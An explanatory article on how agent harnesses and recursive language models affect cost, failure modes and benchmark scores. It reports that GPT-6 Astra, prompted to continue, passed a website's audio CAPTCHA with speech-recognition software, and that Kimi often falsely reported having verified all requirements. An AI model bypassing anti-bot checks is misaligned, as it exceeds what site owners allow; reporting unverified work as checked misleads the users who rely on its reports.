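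An August version of Arjmandi's study contained such an error. Providers cache text from earlier calls and charge less when an agent sends it again. Some software includes cached text in its count of input tokens, and some reports it separately. The count for deepagents already included it, but Arjmandi's program added it again, so an input of 1,000 tokens could appear as 1,950. The August version put deepagents' cost per solved task at 2.6 times that of Anthropic's harness. The corrected ratio is 1.3 to 1.6 for Claude and about 1.2 for GPT-5.5. The Claude ratio is still uncertain because 58 runs have no usage records. It could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3, depending on which harness incurred the missing costs.

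Studies with more consistent accounting still find large differences in cost or token use between harnesses, but only for some models. In Liu and Han's tests, the most expensive harness cost 8% more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5 and three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash, with no detectable gain in solved tasks. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in every harness. Li and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra cost $19.94 per Terminal-Bench task in DeepSeek Harness and $4.66 in PI, where it also scored higher.

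With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent had the shortest prompt of the harnesses but used the most tokens. It sends 800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 16,600 for Claude Code, but it needed 141 steps where Claude Code needed 104, and its history grew at each step.

### How the runs failed

Harnesses also affect how agents fail. In Vats and Golev's tests, Goose runs usually ended with the agent stopping when it was stuck. OpenHands runs more often ended with a wrong solution or ran out of turns, and OpenCode runs tended to run out of time. The pattern was much the same for both models. The set-up explains part of it, since OpenCode had no turn limit and so could not run out of turns.

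Agents sometimes solve a task but don't recognise that they can stop. Arjmandi stopped agents after 20 minutes and graded whatever code they had written, and 22 of the 81 runs that hit the limit passed. With Claude Opus 4.8, 32 of 160 runs in deepagents hit the limit, against one in Anthropic's harness. The two harnesses look equal when only the code is graded, but a user would face long waits more often with deepagents.

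In Li and colleagues' runs, success often depended on whether the harness reported problems to the model. PI sets no default time limit on shell commands, and 34 runs hung on a final command that never returned. In one image-editing task, Kimi started a graphics program without telling it to quit. The run hung in PI until the 40-minute deadline, but in openJiuwen the shell stopped waiting after 300 seconds and reported a timeout, and Kimi then found the mistake and completed the task. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on more than half of its shell commands in PI, which helps to explain why PI suited it.

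OpenHands stops a run when the agent repeats the same failing action. This ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi kept resubmitting an edit that lacked a required part. Liu and Han attribute OpenCode's poor results with Qwen3.8-27B partly to its practice of stopping when a response reaches its maximum length, where Claude Code asks the model to continue. Of the 34 attempts that ended this way, 33 failed.

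A programmer could fix most of these problems in code without giving the model any new advice about how to work. The advice that the harness gave had less effect. In 54 of the 63 Terminal-Bench tasks, openJiuwen prompted Kimi to re-check every requirement before finishing, but this did not decide the outcome in any of the matched runs that Li and colleagues read. Of Kimi's 45 failures in openJiuwen, 35 ended with a report that it had verified everything. In one, Kimi had to reproduce a video signal exactly. It compared one frame of its own model with a different frame of the output, found no mismatch, and repeated the faulty comparison in its final check.

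Another harness prompt raised the score in a way users may not want. GPT-6 Astra reached a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots off a website, and asked the user to complete it. In two harnesses, the run ended there with no points. Another harness, openJiuwen, twice sent the model a standard message to continue working. The model then used speech-recognition software to pass the audio version of the test and earned full marks.

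### A worked example: GPT-6 Luna and Claude Fable 5.2

When the effect of a harness depends on the model, statisticians call it an interaction. A comparison by Ramp, a business-software company, gives a simple example. Ramp ran coding agents in their usual harnesses and in a generic one that offered only a shell. The blogger micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, reproduces some of the scores:

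| Model | Usual harness | Generic harness | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 52.4% | 42.6% | 9.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.4% | 73.0% | 0.4 points |

The two differences, 9.8 and 0.4 points, are 9.4 points apart. This gap would be zero if the usual harness helped both models equally. All the published scores are multiples of 0.2%, which is consistent with 500 attempts per score. If those attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about 1 to 18 points.

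Even that interval overstates the evidence, because micjm chose the models with the largest and smallest losses. Suppose the generic harness lowered every model's score by the same number of points, and chance added an error of about 3 points to each measured loss. Among 13 models, the largest and smallest losses would still typically be about 10 points apart, which would look like a large interaction between model and harness even though there was none.

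micjm also plotted all 13 models against Artificial Analysis' intelligence index, which avoids this problem. Weaker models tended to lose more, but the index explained only 30% of the variation, and chance alone would produce a trend this strong about one time in twenty (p = 0.051).

The company that made the model may matter as much as the model's strength. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra each lost 9.8 points, while Anthropic's Fable 5.2 lost almost nothing and its Opus 5.5 gained 3.4. Muse Wonder lost only 0.8 points, though its index score of 41 is close to Terra's 42. The usual harness differed by company, so a small loss may mean either that the model needs little help or that its usual harness provides little.

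### Do better models need less harness?

Comparing models from one company removes some of that doubt. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* tested three sizes of GPT-5.4 in Codex and in a harness with only a terminal. The full-size model scored 4.2 points higher in Codex, the mini version 12.4 points higher and the nano version 14.7 points higher. These results, the Nemotron results and Anthropic's decision to keep the full prompt for its older models are together fairly good evidence that stronger models within a family need less help with coding.

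The strongest models can also do without much of the harness. Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38 of Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks in all three harnesses, including mini-SWE-agent, which has only one tool. Removing Claude Code's editing tools, removing its shell, or using a version from a year earlier each changed Claude Opus 5's result by at most one task. However, Opus 5.5 solved 93% to 95% of the easier tasks in every harness, so those tasks can show little improvement from a better harness.

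The claim doesn't hold as a general rule. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the weakest of Liu and Han's seven models, did no worse in mini-SWE-agent than in the two elaborate harnesses. Claude Opus 5, one of the strongest models that Li and colleagues tested, solved 36 tasks in OpenHands and only 19 in PI, while GPT-6 Astra did better in PI. Strong models seem to need fewer instructions for familiar work, but they still do badly when the control code doesn't suit the way they tend to work.

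Some of that familiarity comes from training on a particular harness. Liu and Han cite research in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when they moved to another. So a model that needs no instructions for repairing code may have learned that specific routine, and might still need guidance for work with different tools and no tests to run.

Results outside coding are mixed. Liu and Han tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on spreadsheet tasks and found that its scores differed by no more than 2 points between harnesses. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) found that, on this benchmark for general assistants, a plain ReAct loop cost more than more structured scaffolds and recovered from errors least often, but gave Claude Opus its best score on the easier questions. In Li and colleagues' benchmark of professional work, Kimi scored 25 points higher in openJiuwen than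 in PI on 19 life-science tasks, but 2 points lower on 18 computing and mathematics tasks. Those samples are small, but they suggest that a harness could seem unnecessary for programming and still matter for life-science work.

The coding studies are least informative about very long inputs. A repository may contain millions of tokens, but an agent can usually search for the few files that matter. In openJiuwen, Kimi's history grew long enough to trigger compression in only one of 63 Terminal-Bench tasks and one of 120 tasks in a test of general terminal use, so the agent rarely had to decide what to keep. Finding the right file doesn't help with a task like OOLONG, where nearly every entry affects the answer. Even with a shell, the model would have to work out how to split the input.

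## How recursive language models read input larger than their window

Zhang and colleagues designed the recursive language model, or RLM, for tasks like OOLONG, where finding the right passage is not enough. An RLM is a harness around an existing model that keeps the long input in a program variable. The model decides how to split the work by writing code that inspects the variable and makes sub-calls to a language model on pieces of it.

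### The loop, line by line

The variable sits in a REPL, a programming session that runs code as it arrives, returns whatever the code prints and keeps its variables between steps. The model that writes the code is the root model. The algorithm runs like this:

1. The harness opens a REPL and stores the whole input in it as a variable.
2. It adds a function that code can use to make sub-calls.
3. It starts the root model's history with a brief description of the input: how long it is, how it begins and how code can reach the rest.
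4. The root model reads the history and writes some code.
5. The REPL runs the code, which might search the input, cut it up, or loop through the pieces and make a sub-call on each. The results stay in variables.
6. The harness adds the code to the history, with a shortened version of anything the code printed.
7. If the code has stored a value in a variable named Final, the harness returns that value to the user. Otherwise it goes back to step 4.

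The root model's history still grows with each turn, but not with the length of the input. GPT-5's window holds 272,000 tokens. If each turn adds 2,000, the window has room for about 136 turns, whether the input is 100,000 tokens or 10 million. A single turn can launch thousands of sub-calls.

In the basic version, a sub-call is an ordinary model call that reads its piece of the input and answers. A sub-call can also be an RLM with its own REPL. In their GPT-5 tests, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the root model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for sub-calls.

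In one run, GPT-5 had to name the winner of a beauty pageant at a town festival named after a vegetable stew. The input was 1,000 documents, or 8.3 million tokens. GPT-5 wrote code to search for words from the question, such as "festival", and for guesses of its own, such as "La Union", a province of the Philippines. It then made one sub-call to read a document that looked promising and two more sub-calls to check the name. The answer was right, and the run cost 8 cents. Having GPT-5-mini read all the documents would have cost about $2.

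### Three differences from an ordinary agent

Zhang and colleagues contrast the RLM with an agent that can also run code and make sub-calls but has the user's input in its context window.

The RLM's variable gives the root model a symbolic handle on the input, a name that code can use in place of the text. The model can write an instruction about the first thousand lines without reading or copying them. One of the comparison agents, based on CodeAct, had no such handle, so its code had to include all the data it used. To process 800 lines, it would have had to type out all 800 again.

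An RLM can also return a variable as its answer. In one OOLONG-Pairs run, the answer was a list of 10,731 pairs, which the root model produced by writing a line of code that joined them. An ordinary agent would have to write out the whole list while keeping track of its place, which would take about 86,000 tokens at roughly eight tokens a pair.

Finally, the RLM makes its sub-calls from code. An ordinary agent writes out each sub-call as a separate action, which works for five pieces but is impractical for a thousand. The RLM puts one sub-call inside a loop that runs as many times as needed.

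Some commercial agents have since adopted parts of this design. Lumer, Paul and colleagues (2026) note in *Recursive Agent Harnesses* that Anthropic's "dynamic workflows" let a coding agent write a script that launches many other agents. An agent that keeps its input in a file can also refer to that input without loading all of it into its window.

### A thousand entries to label and pair

Suppose the input is a list of 1,000 questions with no category labels, and the user wants every pair in which both questions are about a place. The table assumes 40 tokens per question, 200 tokens of instructions per sub-call, and a price of 25 cents per million input tokens, the rate implied by Zhang and colleagues' estimates for GPT-5-mini. The table excludes the cost of the replies.

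| Plan | Sub-calls | Tokens read | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one question per call, pair in code | 1,000 | 240,000 | 6 cents |
| Label 50 questions per call, pair in code | 20 | 44,000 | 1 cent |
| Ask a model about every pair | 499,500 | 140 million | $35 |

All three plans are meant to produce the same list of pairs, but the last costs about 3,200 times as much as the one that uses batches. Once the questions have labels, pairing them takes no judgement. If 200 are about places, a few lines of code can list all 19,900 pairs at almost no cost.

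Increasing the batch size saves fewer and fewer tokens. A single sub-call on all 1,000 questions would read 40,200 tokens, only slightly fewer than the batches, and would bring back the problem of judging a long list at once. Pairing also compounds labelling errors. If 95% of the labels are right and errors are independent, both labels are right in only about 90% of pairs.

Labeling statements one at a time isn't enough for some tasks, such as finding pairs that contradict each other. The root model could then send the batches of 50 two at a time, which would cover every pair in 190 sub-calls and cost about 20 cents. An RLM allows any of these plans, so the cost depends heavily on which one the root model chooses.

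Zhang and colleagues published two runs by Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model from 2025, that show how much its choice of method varies. In one run, it had to pair users according to the kinds of questions they had asked. It labelled 787 questions in batches of 100, found 131 users who qualified, and used code to list the pairs in two thousandths of a second. It then failed to return the variable containing them properly, repeated the work five times, and finally wrote out an answer directly, which was wrong. The run cost $1.12.

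In the other run, Qwen3-Coder had to compare how often two categories appeared among 3,182 questions. It wrote a function that made a separate sub-call for each question, whereas GPT-5 would make about ten sub-calls for the whole task. Qwen3-Coder's answer was correct, even though the last code shown stops after about 1,000 questions and the task forbade estimates.

### Results with GPT-5

Zhang and colleagues tested the RLM on OOLONG, OOLONG-Pairs, BrowseComp-Plus and CodeQA. BrowseComp-Plus consists of research questions whose answers combine facts from several documents in a set of 1,000, which totals 6 to 11 million tokens. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about code repositories of up to 4.2 million tokens. OOLONG-Pairs is scored by F1, which falls when an answer leaves out correct pairs or includes wrong ones. These results show what the harness added to a 2025 model, GPT-5.

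| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Summarising agent | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| CodeAct with sub-calls | 24.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 28.4 |
| RLM without sub-calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.5 | 58.0 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents didn't fit in its window, so that score doesn't measure how well it reads. The summarising agent, which compacts its history whenever the window fills, is a better baseline. The RLM answered about 31 more of the 150 questions than the agent did. The agent used the small GPT-5-nano to write its summaries, but using GPT-5 instead made little difference in a check on 20 questions.

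The OOLONG inputs did fit in the window. The 12.5-point gain on OOLONG is about six of the 50 tasks and could be partly luck, although Qwen3-Coder gained 12 points on the same tasks.

The jump from 0.1 to 58.0 on OOLONG-Pairs is far too large to be luck, but it reflects two separate advantages. The RLM can split up the reading, and it can return thousands of pairs without writing them out. A model that labelled every question correctly could still fail this benchmark by stopping halfway through the list of pairs.

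### How much the sub-calls add

An ablation removes the RLM's sub-calls, so the root model can still search and split the input with code, but no other model reads the pieces. With GPT-5, this lowered every score, by 3 to 4 points on CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus and by 14 to 20 on the two OOLONG tasks. With Qwen3-Coder, it raised the score on CodeQA from 56.0 to 66.0 and on BrowseComp-Plus from 44.7 to 46.0.

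Code can find a file that mentions a certain function, but it can't easily tell whether a question is about a place. Without sub-calls, Qwen3-Coder had to guess from keywords. GPT-5 scored lower on OOLONG in the version without sub-calls than it did alone.

*Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, 2026) argues that recursion is not the main source of the RLM's gains. It presents an alternative called self-reflective program search, or SRLM, which runs the root model eight times on the same task and keeps the runs that gave the most common answer. SRLM then picks one of these runs using two signs of uncertainty: the confidence the model reported at each step and the number of tokens it wrote.

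For each run, SRLM adds up the logarithms of the confidence values and multiplies the sum by the run's length. It then picks the run with the score closest to zero. For a run with two steps, at 90% and 80% confidence, the logarithms add up to -0.33, so the score is about -657 if the run took 2,000 tokens and -1,643 if it took 5,000. SRLM would pick the shorter run. By the paper's formulas, though, all the runs that reach this stage share one answer, so the vote probably determines most results. The score can affect the result only if it also breaks ties between equally common answers.

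SRLM beat the RLM on all three benchmarks tested. With Qwen3-Coder, it raised the BrowseComp-Plus score from 37.1 to 59.7. Even without sub-calls, SRLM beat the full RLM in five of six comparisons and nearly matched it in the sixth. But these results compare eight SRLM runs with one RLM run. The eight run in parallel, so the user doesn't wait longer, but all eight cost money.

Alizadeh and colleagues' replication of the RLM includes a fairer test of recursion, which keeps the number of runs the same and removes only the sub-calls. The table shows how many points sub-calls added in the original experiments and in the replication.

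| Model and experiment | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, original | +4.0 | +3.3 | +20.5 |
| GPT-5, replication | -5.7 | -3.7 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder, original | -10.0 | -1.3 | +4.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder, replication | +6.0 | +0.8 | +6.6 |

On CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, the effect of sub-calls changed direction between the two experiments for both models, so the ablation that favoured Qwen3-Coder without sub-calls is weak evidence. The replication is probably more reliable, because a single run of 50 tasks cannot produce scores such as 59.8%, so they must be averages over several runs.

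Sub-calls helped on OOLONG in all four cases. In the original experiments they also helped both models on OOLONG-Pairs, by 14.1 points with GPT-5 and 5.8 with Qwen3-Coder, but the replication did not include that benchmark. So the argument against recursion holds up well for search, where most of the benefit comes from keeping the input in a variable, but is much weaker for tasks in which a model has to judge every entry.

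### Short inputs and long bills

When an input fits comfortably in the window, the RLM can do worse than a single call, and the length at which it starts to do better depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues found a small loss with GPT-5 on short inputs and a consistent gain beyond about 16,000 tokens. Alizadeh and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, including questions about dialogues and ordinary documents, and found that the RLM often did worse than the model alone on inputs shorter than 131,000 tokens.

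*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) found larger losses with two open-weight models. On its own, DeepSeek v3.2 solved all 20 S-NIAH tasks, taking 3.6 seconds on average. As an RLM, it solved 85% and took 89 seconds. When its sub-calls could also write code and make their own sub-calls, it solved 70% and took almost six minutes. One task asked for "magic numbers" hidden in the text. DeepSeek answered with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are the magic numbers of nuclear physics, not the ones in the text.

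On OOLONG inputs of up to 65,000 tokens, Kimi K2's score fell from 86.6 to 60.0 when it ran as an RLM. In some of its failures, it returned the line of code that would print the answer instead of the answer itself. DeepSeek's score rose from 0 to 42.1, but it had scored 0 because it wrote long explanations where the test required a fixed format. The test had 20 tasks and one run per setting, so only the largest of these differences mean much.

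The cost of an RLM is also hard to predict. Across the tasks that GPT-5 could attempt alone, the median RLM run cost less than the median run of GPT-5 alone. But on OOLONG, the RLM cost 43 cents on average, three times as much as GPT-5 alone. The standard deviation was 85 cents for the RLM and 2 cents for GPT-5 alone. A few very expensive runs can produce such figures. For example, if 96 out of 100 runs cost 26 cents each and the other four cost $4.50 each, the average would be 43 cents and the standard deviation 83 cents.

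Long runs were also slow, partly because Zhang and colleagues' software made the sub-calls one after another. Running them in parallel would save time but wouldn't reduce the cost.

### Stronger sub-calls and newer models

An RLM's basic sub-call can only read and reply. Lumer and colleagues replaced it with a complete agent that has its own files and search tools and can run code. They tested this on 199 OOLONG tasks with inputs from 1,000 to 4 million tokens, and took the other scores from earlier work on the same benchmark. All four rows use GPT-5.

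| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Whole input in the window | 59.2 |
| RLM | 64.4 |
| Codex, a coding agent | 71.8 |
| Full agents as sub-calls | 81.4 |

Codex beat the RLM without launching any helpers, mostly by writing search patterns. This is further evidence that an ordinary coding agent can handle some long inputs if it keeps them in files. Full agents did better still, reaching 89.8 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Lumer and colleagues did not measure how many tokens their GPT-5 runs used, so some of the improvement may come from using more tokens. With GPT-5, scores also fell from above 90 on inputs of up to 16,000 tokens to between 53 and 67 on inputs of a million or more.

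The best evidence for newer models comes from *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026). They tested two open-weight Qwen models on eight long-input benchmarks before any training in the harness. The scores below are averages.

| Set-up | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| PI, with the input in a file | 19.0 | 34.9 |
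| REPL without sub-calls | 16.1 | 36.5 |
| RLM | 15.3 | 46.1 |

The newer and stronger Qwen3.8-27B gained an average of 15.6 points as an RLM, while the older model lost 7.3. About half of the newer model's gain comes from BrowseComp-Plus, this time run with the full collection of about 456 million tokens. Qwen3.8-27B alone scored zero on it. Without that benchmark, the average gain is 8.6 points. The RLM did slightly worse than Qwen3.8-27B alone on two of the eight benchmarks, including the one with the shortest inputs, about 31,000 tokens.

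Sub-calls seem to matter more here than in the Apple team's results, since the RLM scored 9.6 points higher than the REPL without them. The comparison doesn't fully isolate their effect, because the version without sub-calls also showed the model everything its code printed, which fills the window faster.

Qwen3.8-27B is well short of the leading models of late 2026. The same paper includes GPT-6 Astra as an RLM, but only as a reference line beside its training curves, so it doesn't show how much the harness helps GPT-6 Astra. Qwen3.8-27B also didn't make full use of the harness. It launched no sub-calls in 57% of its runs, and a third of its runs reached the 40-turn limit.

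## What recursive language models still have to be told

An RLM leaves the model to decide how to split its input, but in their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues still began each run with a system prompt about how to work in the REPL. GPT-5 received the same prompt for every kind of task, from searching documents to pairing users. The prompt is general, but much of it is still hand-written advice on decisions that come up in any long task.

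### Advice inside the prompt

Part of the text only describes the equipment. It names the variable that holds the input, gives the input's length, and explains how to make a sub-call and print results. A model could not guess these facts. The rest recommends a way of working:

| Decision | Advice to GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| When to delegate | Use sub-calls "as much as possible" |
| How much to send | A sub-call can take about 500,000 characters, so ten documents at a time is workable |
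| How to split | Follow worked examples, one of which splits the input at its headings, summarises each section and answers from the summaries |
| What to keep | Store results in variables and build the answer from them |
| When to stop | Give a final answer only when the task is complete |

The prompt also tells the model to think step by step, make a plan and carry it out immediately. Developers wrote similar instructions for Claude before it had built-in reasoning, but GPT-5 already had that ability.

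The example with headings would be a poor guide to OOLONG, because a summary of 100 questions would rarely give the number about a place. Yet when Zhang and colleagues varied the examples in the prompt, including sample RLM runs greatly improved GPT-5's OOLONG scores, even if the sample had nothing to do with the task. The samples probably helped by showing what a run in the REPL looks like, since an unrelated one can't have given GPT-5 the right way to split the list. They also improved GPT-5's first attempt at splitting the input, which mattered for the final score even though GPT-5 often recovered from a bad start.

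A general prompt can still reflect the tests its writers had in mind. The prompt for the version without sub-calls includes an example search for the words "magic" and "number", and the phrase "special magic numbers" appears in S-NIAH questions. Zhang and colleagues published no S-NIAH score for that version, so the example didn't inflate any of their results.

### A different prompt for each model

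Zhang and colleagues wrote the prompt for GPT-5. When they gave it to Qwen3-Coder, the model made thousands of sub-calls on basic tasks. They then added a paragraph warning that sub-calls are expensive and telling the model to put as much as it reasonably could into each one.

The warning contradicts itself. It recommends about 200,000 characters per sub-call, but its example divides 1,000 lines into batches of five. Lines in the published OOLONG-Pairs run averaged about 98 characters, so a batch of five would hold roughly 500 characters, 400 times less than recommended. For a list of 3,182 such questions, the difference is large:

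| Rule | Sub-calls needed |
|---|---|
| One question per call | 3,182 |
| Five questions per call, as in the example | 637 |
| 200,000 characters per call, as recommended | 2 |

Qwen3-Coder made about 500 sub-calls on average in the OOLONG runs it got right. That is much closer to the example than to the recommendation, so the model may have copied the example. But a mix of very long and very short runs could produce the same average.

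Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model with a window of about 32,000 tokens, needed a third version of the prompt, which recommends two or three documents per sub-call instead of ten. This version also equates 32,000 tokens with about 100,000 characters in one place and 24,000 in another. A model that followed the lower figure would leave three quarters of the window empty.

Programmers who reuse the RLM inherit these adjustments. *RLM System Prompts and Parsing Utilities for the REPL Environment*, a file based on the official code, keeps a separate prompt for Qwen3-Coder that includes the cost warning. The RLM prompt therefore works much better across tasks than across models, and someone has to watch how each new model behaves and correct the advice.

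### Plans returned as answers

In these experiments, a model ends its run by writing FINAL with the answer in brackets, or FINAL_VAR with the name of a variable that contains the answer. Some models put their plan inside the FINAL marker, so the user would receive that instead of an answer. Zhang and colleagues added minor safeguards but still describe the method as brittle.

Format errors were common even in runs that partly succeeded. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,250 runs by Qwen3-Coder as training material for Qwen3-8B, and discarded those that scored zero or ended after one turn. In the remaining runs, they report, 16% of turns misused FINAL and 13% misused FINAL_VAR. For example, Qwen3-Coder often put a variable's name in FINAL, which returns the name instead of the variable's contents. They corrected the common mistakes with a program before training.

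Prime Intellect (2026), an AI developer, uses a different design in *Recursive Language Models: the paradigm of 2026*. Its harness stores the answer in a variable with a separate "ready" setting. The model can write a draft, print it and correct it over several turns, and the run ends only when the model changes the setting to true. The model still has to learn this rule from the prompt, but it no longer ends the run by accident when it outputs a plan.

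Sometimes the harness causes the failure. When Wang first ran Kimi K2 as an RLM, every run failed because the model enclosed its reasoning in tags that the harness couldn't parse. Wang fixed this with code that removed the tags. Someone who saw only the scores would have concluded that Kimi K2 could not work as an RLM.

### When tips help and when they backfire

Prime Intellect tested how much task-specific tips help a model. It ran GPT-5-mini 50 times each as a standard agent, as an RLM, and as an RLM with a few lines of tips. The tasks were DeepDive (research questions that require web searches), difficult maths problems, OOLONG, and copying short texts exactly.

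In Prime Intellect's RLM, only the sub-calls can search the web, which keeps long web pages out of the root model's history. On DeepDive, GPT-5-mini did worse as an RLM than as a standard agent. It no longer did worse when given tips to divide the question into smaller ones, assign these to sub-calls in parallel, compare the findings and repeat if anything was missing. GPT-5-mini could evidently do the research through sub-calls but didn't organise it well without being told how.

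On the maths problems, the RLM wrote more than the standard agent and scored significantly lower, even though both could run Python with the same libraries and the RLM could have solved each problem the same way. Prime Intellect suspects that training had accustomed GPT-5-mini to an ordinary Python tool. If so, an unfamiliar harness can lower a model's score without removing any of its capabilities. When another tip instructed GPT-5-mini to use sub-calls to break down the problem and check its logic, it still made very few, even with ten minutes per command instead of two, and its scores fell.

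Prime Intellect also tried other models, and the same tips had very different effects:

| Model and task | RLM compared with standard agent | Effect of adding tips to the RLM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, DeepDive | worse | no longer worse |
| GPT-5-mini, OOLONG | better | slight fall |
| GLM 4.6, DeepDive | almost twice the score | fell to just over half the standard agent's score |
| GLM 4.6, OOLONG | above zero, where the agent scored zero | slight rise |
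| GLM 4.6, copying | worse | rose slightly above the standard agent |
| INTELLECT-3, copying | worse | rose above the standard agent |

GLM 4.6 did well on DeepDive until it was given the tips, which called for extensive use of sub-calls. It then stopped making sub-calls, and Prime Intellect doesn't explain why. Without the tips, GLM 4.5 Air made plenty of sub-calls on DeepDive but still did worse than as a standard agent, so the number of sub-calls is a poor measure of how well a model delegates.

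Many of the differences in the table are small enough to treat as ties. If two set-ups both succeed about half the time, their scores over 50 runs each can easily differ by up to 20 percentage points through chance. GLM 4.6's score on DeepDive fell by about two-thirds when the model received the tips, which is harder to explain by chance.

The best strategy also varied within OOLONG, so no single rule about delegation would have suited all three kinds of task. Where the benchmark supplies category labels, GPT-5-mini wrote search patterns, made no sub-calls and got perfect scores at any length. On synthetic lists without labels, the RLM did worse than the standard agent, and tips to scan every chunk with sub-calls made it worse still. On transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, the RLM did much better than the standard agent at around 1.5 million characters, though neither succeeded on anything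 longer.

### Longer hints for longer reasoning

Zhang and colleagues tried much more detailed hints with GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of problems made up of smaller problems that depend on one another. The difficulty here is a long chain of reasoning, not a long input. The hints forbid the root model to solve anything itself. It must:

1. have a sub-call list the smaller problems and which answers each one needs;
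2. send every problem that is ready to a fresh sub-call;
3. check each answer before using it in another problem;
4. keep the checked answers in a variable and assemble the final answer from them.

Such hints leave very little for the model to decide. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | GPT-5.2 with hints | RLM | RLM with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 26.0 | 37.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
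| Chemistry | 37.0 | 27.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 32.0 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 19.1 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 30.0 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Overall | 38.7 | 28.6 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

Without hints, the RLM was excellent at chess and logic but much worse than GPT-5.2 alone at maths and computer science. A likely reason is that the root model tried to solve everything by writing programs, which suits chess puzzles better than competition maths. With the hints, which warn against this, the RLM did better than GPT-5.2 alone in both weak subjects.

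A similar set of hints, without the details about sub-calls, lowered GPT-5.2's overall score when it had no REPL. The advice was of little use without a way to keep the smaller problems apart. The exception was maths, where GPT-5.2 did better with hints alone than the RLM did with hints, so the gain came from the advice and the harness added nothing.

### A second level of recursion

When sub-calls are themselves RLMs (a recursion depth of two instead of one), the model must make another decision about when to delegate. In these experiments, a person set the maximum depth.

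Wang's tests at depth two produced redundant work. In one OOLONG run, DeepSeek v3.2 had to identify which of two categories was more common. It took more than 12 minutes to label the questions one by one, tally them and compare the totals, then returned the whole derivation instead of the short answer the test required. Wang also found runs that kept launching new calls to check answers they already had. DeepSeek's S-NIAH runs were much slower at depth two but used fewer tokens on average, 20,100 instead of 25,200. Wang suggests that some runs crashed early on format errors while others got stuck in a series of small calls.

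The accuracy results are weaker evidence. DeepSeek's OOLONG score fell from 42.1 at depth one to 33.7 at depth two, and Kimi K2's fell from 60.0 to 55.0. With only 20 tasks, DeepSeek's drop is equivalent to fewer than two tasks and Kimi K2's to one.

Zhang and colleagues' own tests show that extra depth can help some models:

| Maximum depth | GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus |
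|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 44.7 |
| 2 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 68.0 |
| 3 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 68.7 |

They blame Qwen3-Coder's losses on syntax errors, which were much more common in its code than in GPT-5's. Such errors compound with depth. If an RLM fails 5% of the time and the root model relies on ten sub-calls that are also RLMs, all eleven will succeed only 57% of the time. But syntax errors can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen3-Coder gained 24 points on BrowseComp-Plus from the same change.

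### Three explanations and how to separate them

A model that does badly as an RLM may be unable to do what the harness requires, such as writing correct code. It may not know enough about the harness, including what a sub-call costs. It may also have the ability and the facts but judge badly when to delegate. The remedy depends on the cause. A few factual lines in the prompt could fix missing knowledge, but they wouldn't help a model that can't write working code.

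The published experiments usually mix the three. The warning to Qwen3-Coder, for instance, supplied a fact about cost, a rule about batching and an example to copy, so its success doesn't tell us which was missing. A cleaner experiment would run one model on the same tasks with four prompts, each adding something to the one before:

| Prompt | What it adds | What a gain would suggest |
|---|---|---|
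| 1 | names of the variable and functions | (starting point) |
| 2 | costs, limits and answer formats | the model lacked knowledge of the harness |
| 3 | a good plan for the particular task, in words | the model judged badly how to split or delegate |
| 4 | working code for that plan | the model couldn't turn the plan into code |

If runs still failed with the fourth prompt, the sub-calls were probably misreading their pieces. The tasks should include some where sub-calls make results worse, as in Prime Intellect's maths problems. Otherwise, a model that always delegates would seem to be delegating only when it helps.

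Zhang and colleagues came close to the third step of this experiment in their later work on Qwen models. They chose 87 tasks that RLM-27B, a version of Qwen3.8-27B trained to work as an RLM, solved 97.5% of the time. They then strung random sets of four together, so that the model had to solve each task to receive the next, with two attempts at each. At 97.5% per task, it should have completed more than 90% of the sets, or slightly fewer because the researchers had picked tasks it happened to do well on. It completed 55.2%, usually working through all four tasks in one growing history.

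They next gave it a hint to solve one task and hand the rest to a fresh RLM. This plan is sensible because each task would start with a clean history, but the completion rate fell to 47.2%. When they trained RLM-27B on examples of the same plan, the rate rose to 77.5%. The model could solve the individual tasks and the hint gave it the strategy, so it probably lacked skill in carrying the strategy out. The hint may also have been badly worded, but it lowered the untrained Qwen3.8-27B's rate too, from 19.3% to 12.4%.

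Judgement about delegation may be trainable as well. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to delegate and how to specify the subtasks, without a separate hand-designed scaffold for recursion.

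## Managing the working context by fixed rules and by prompted choice

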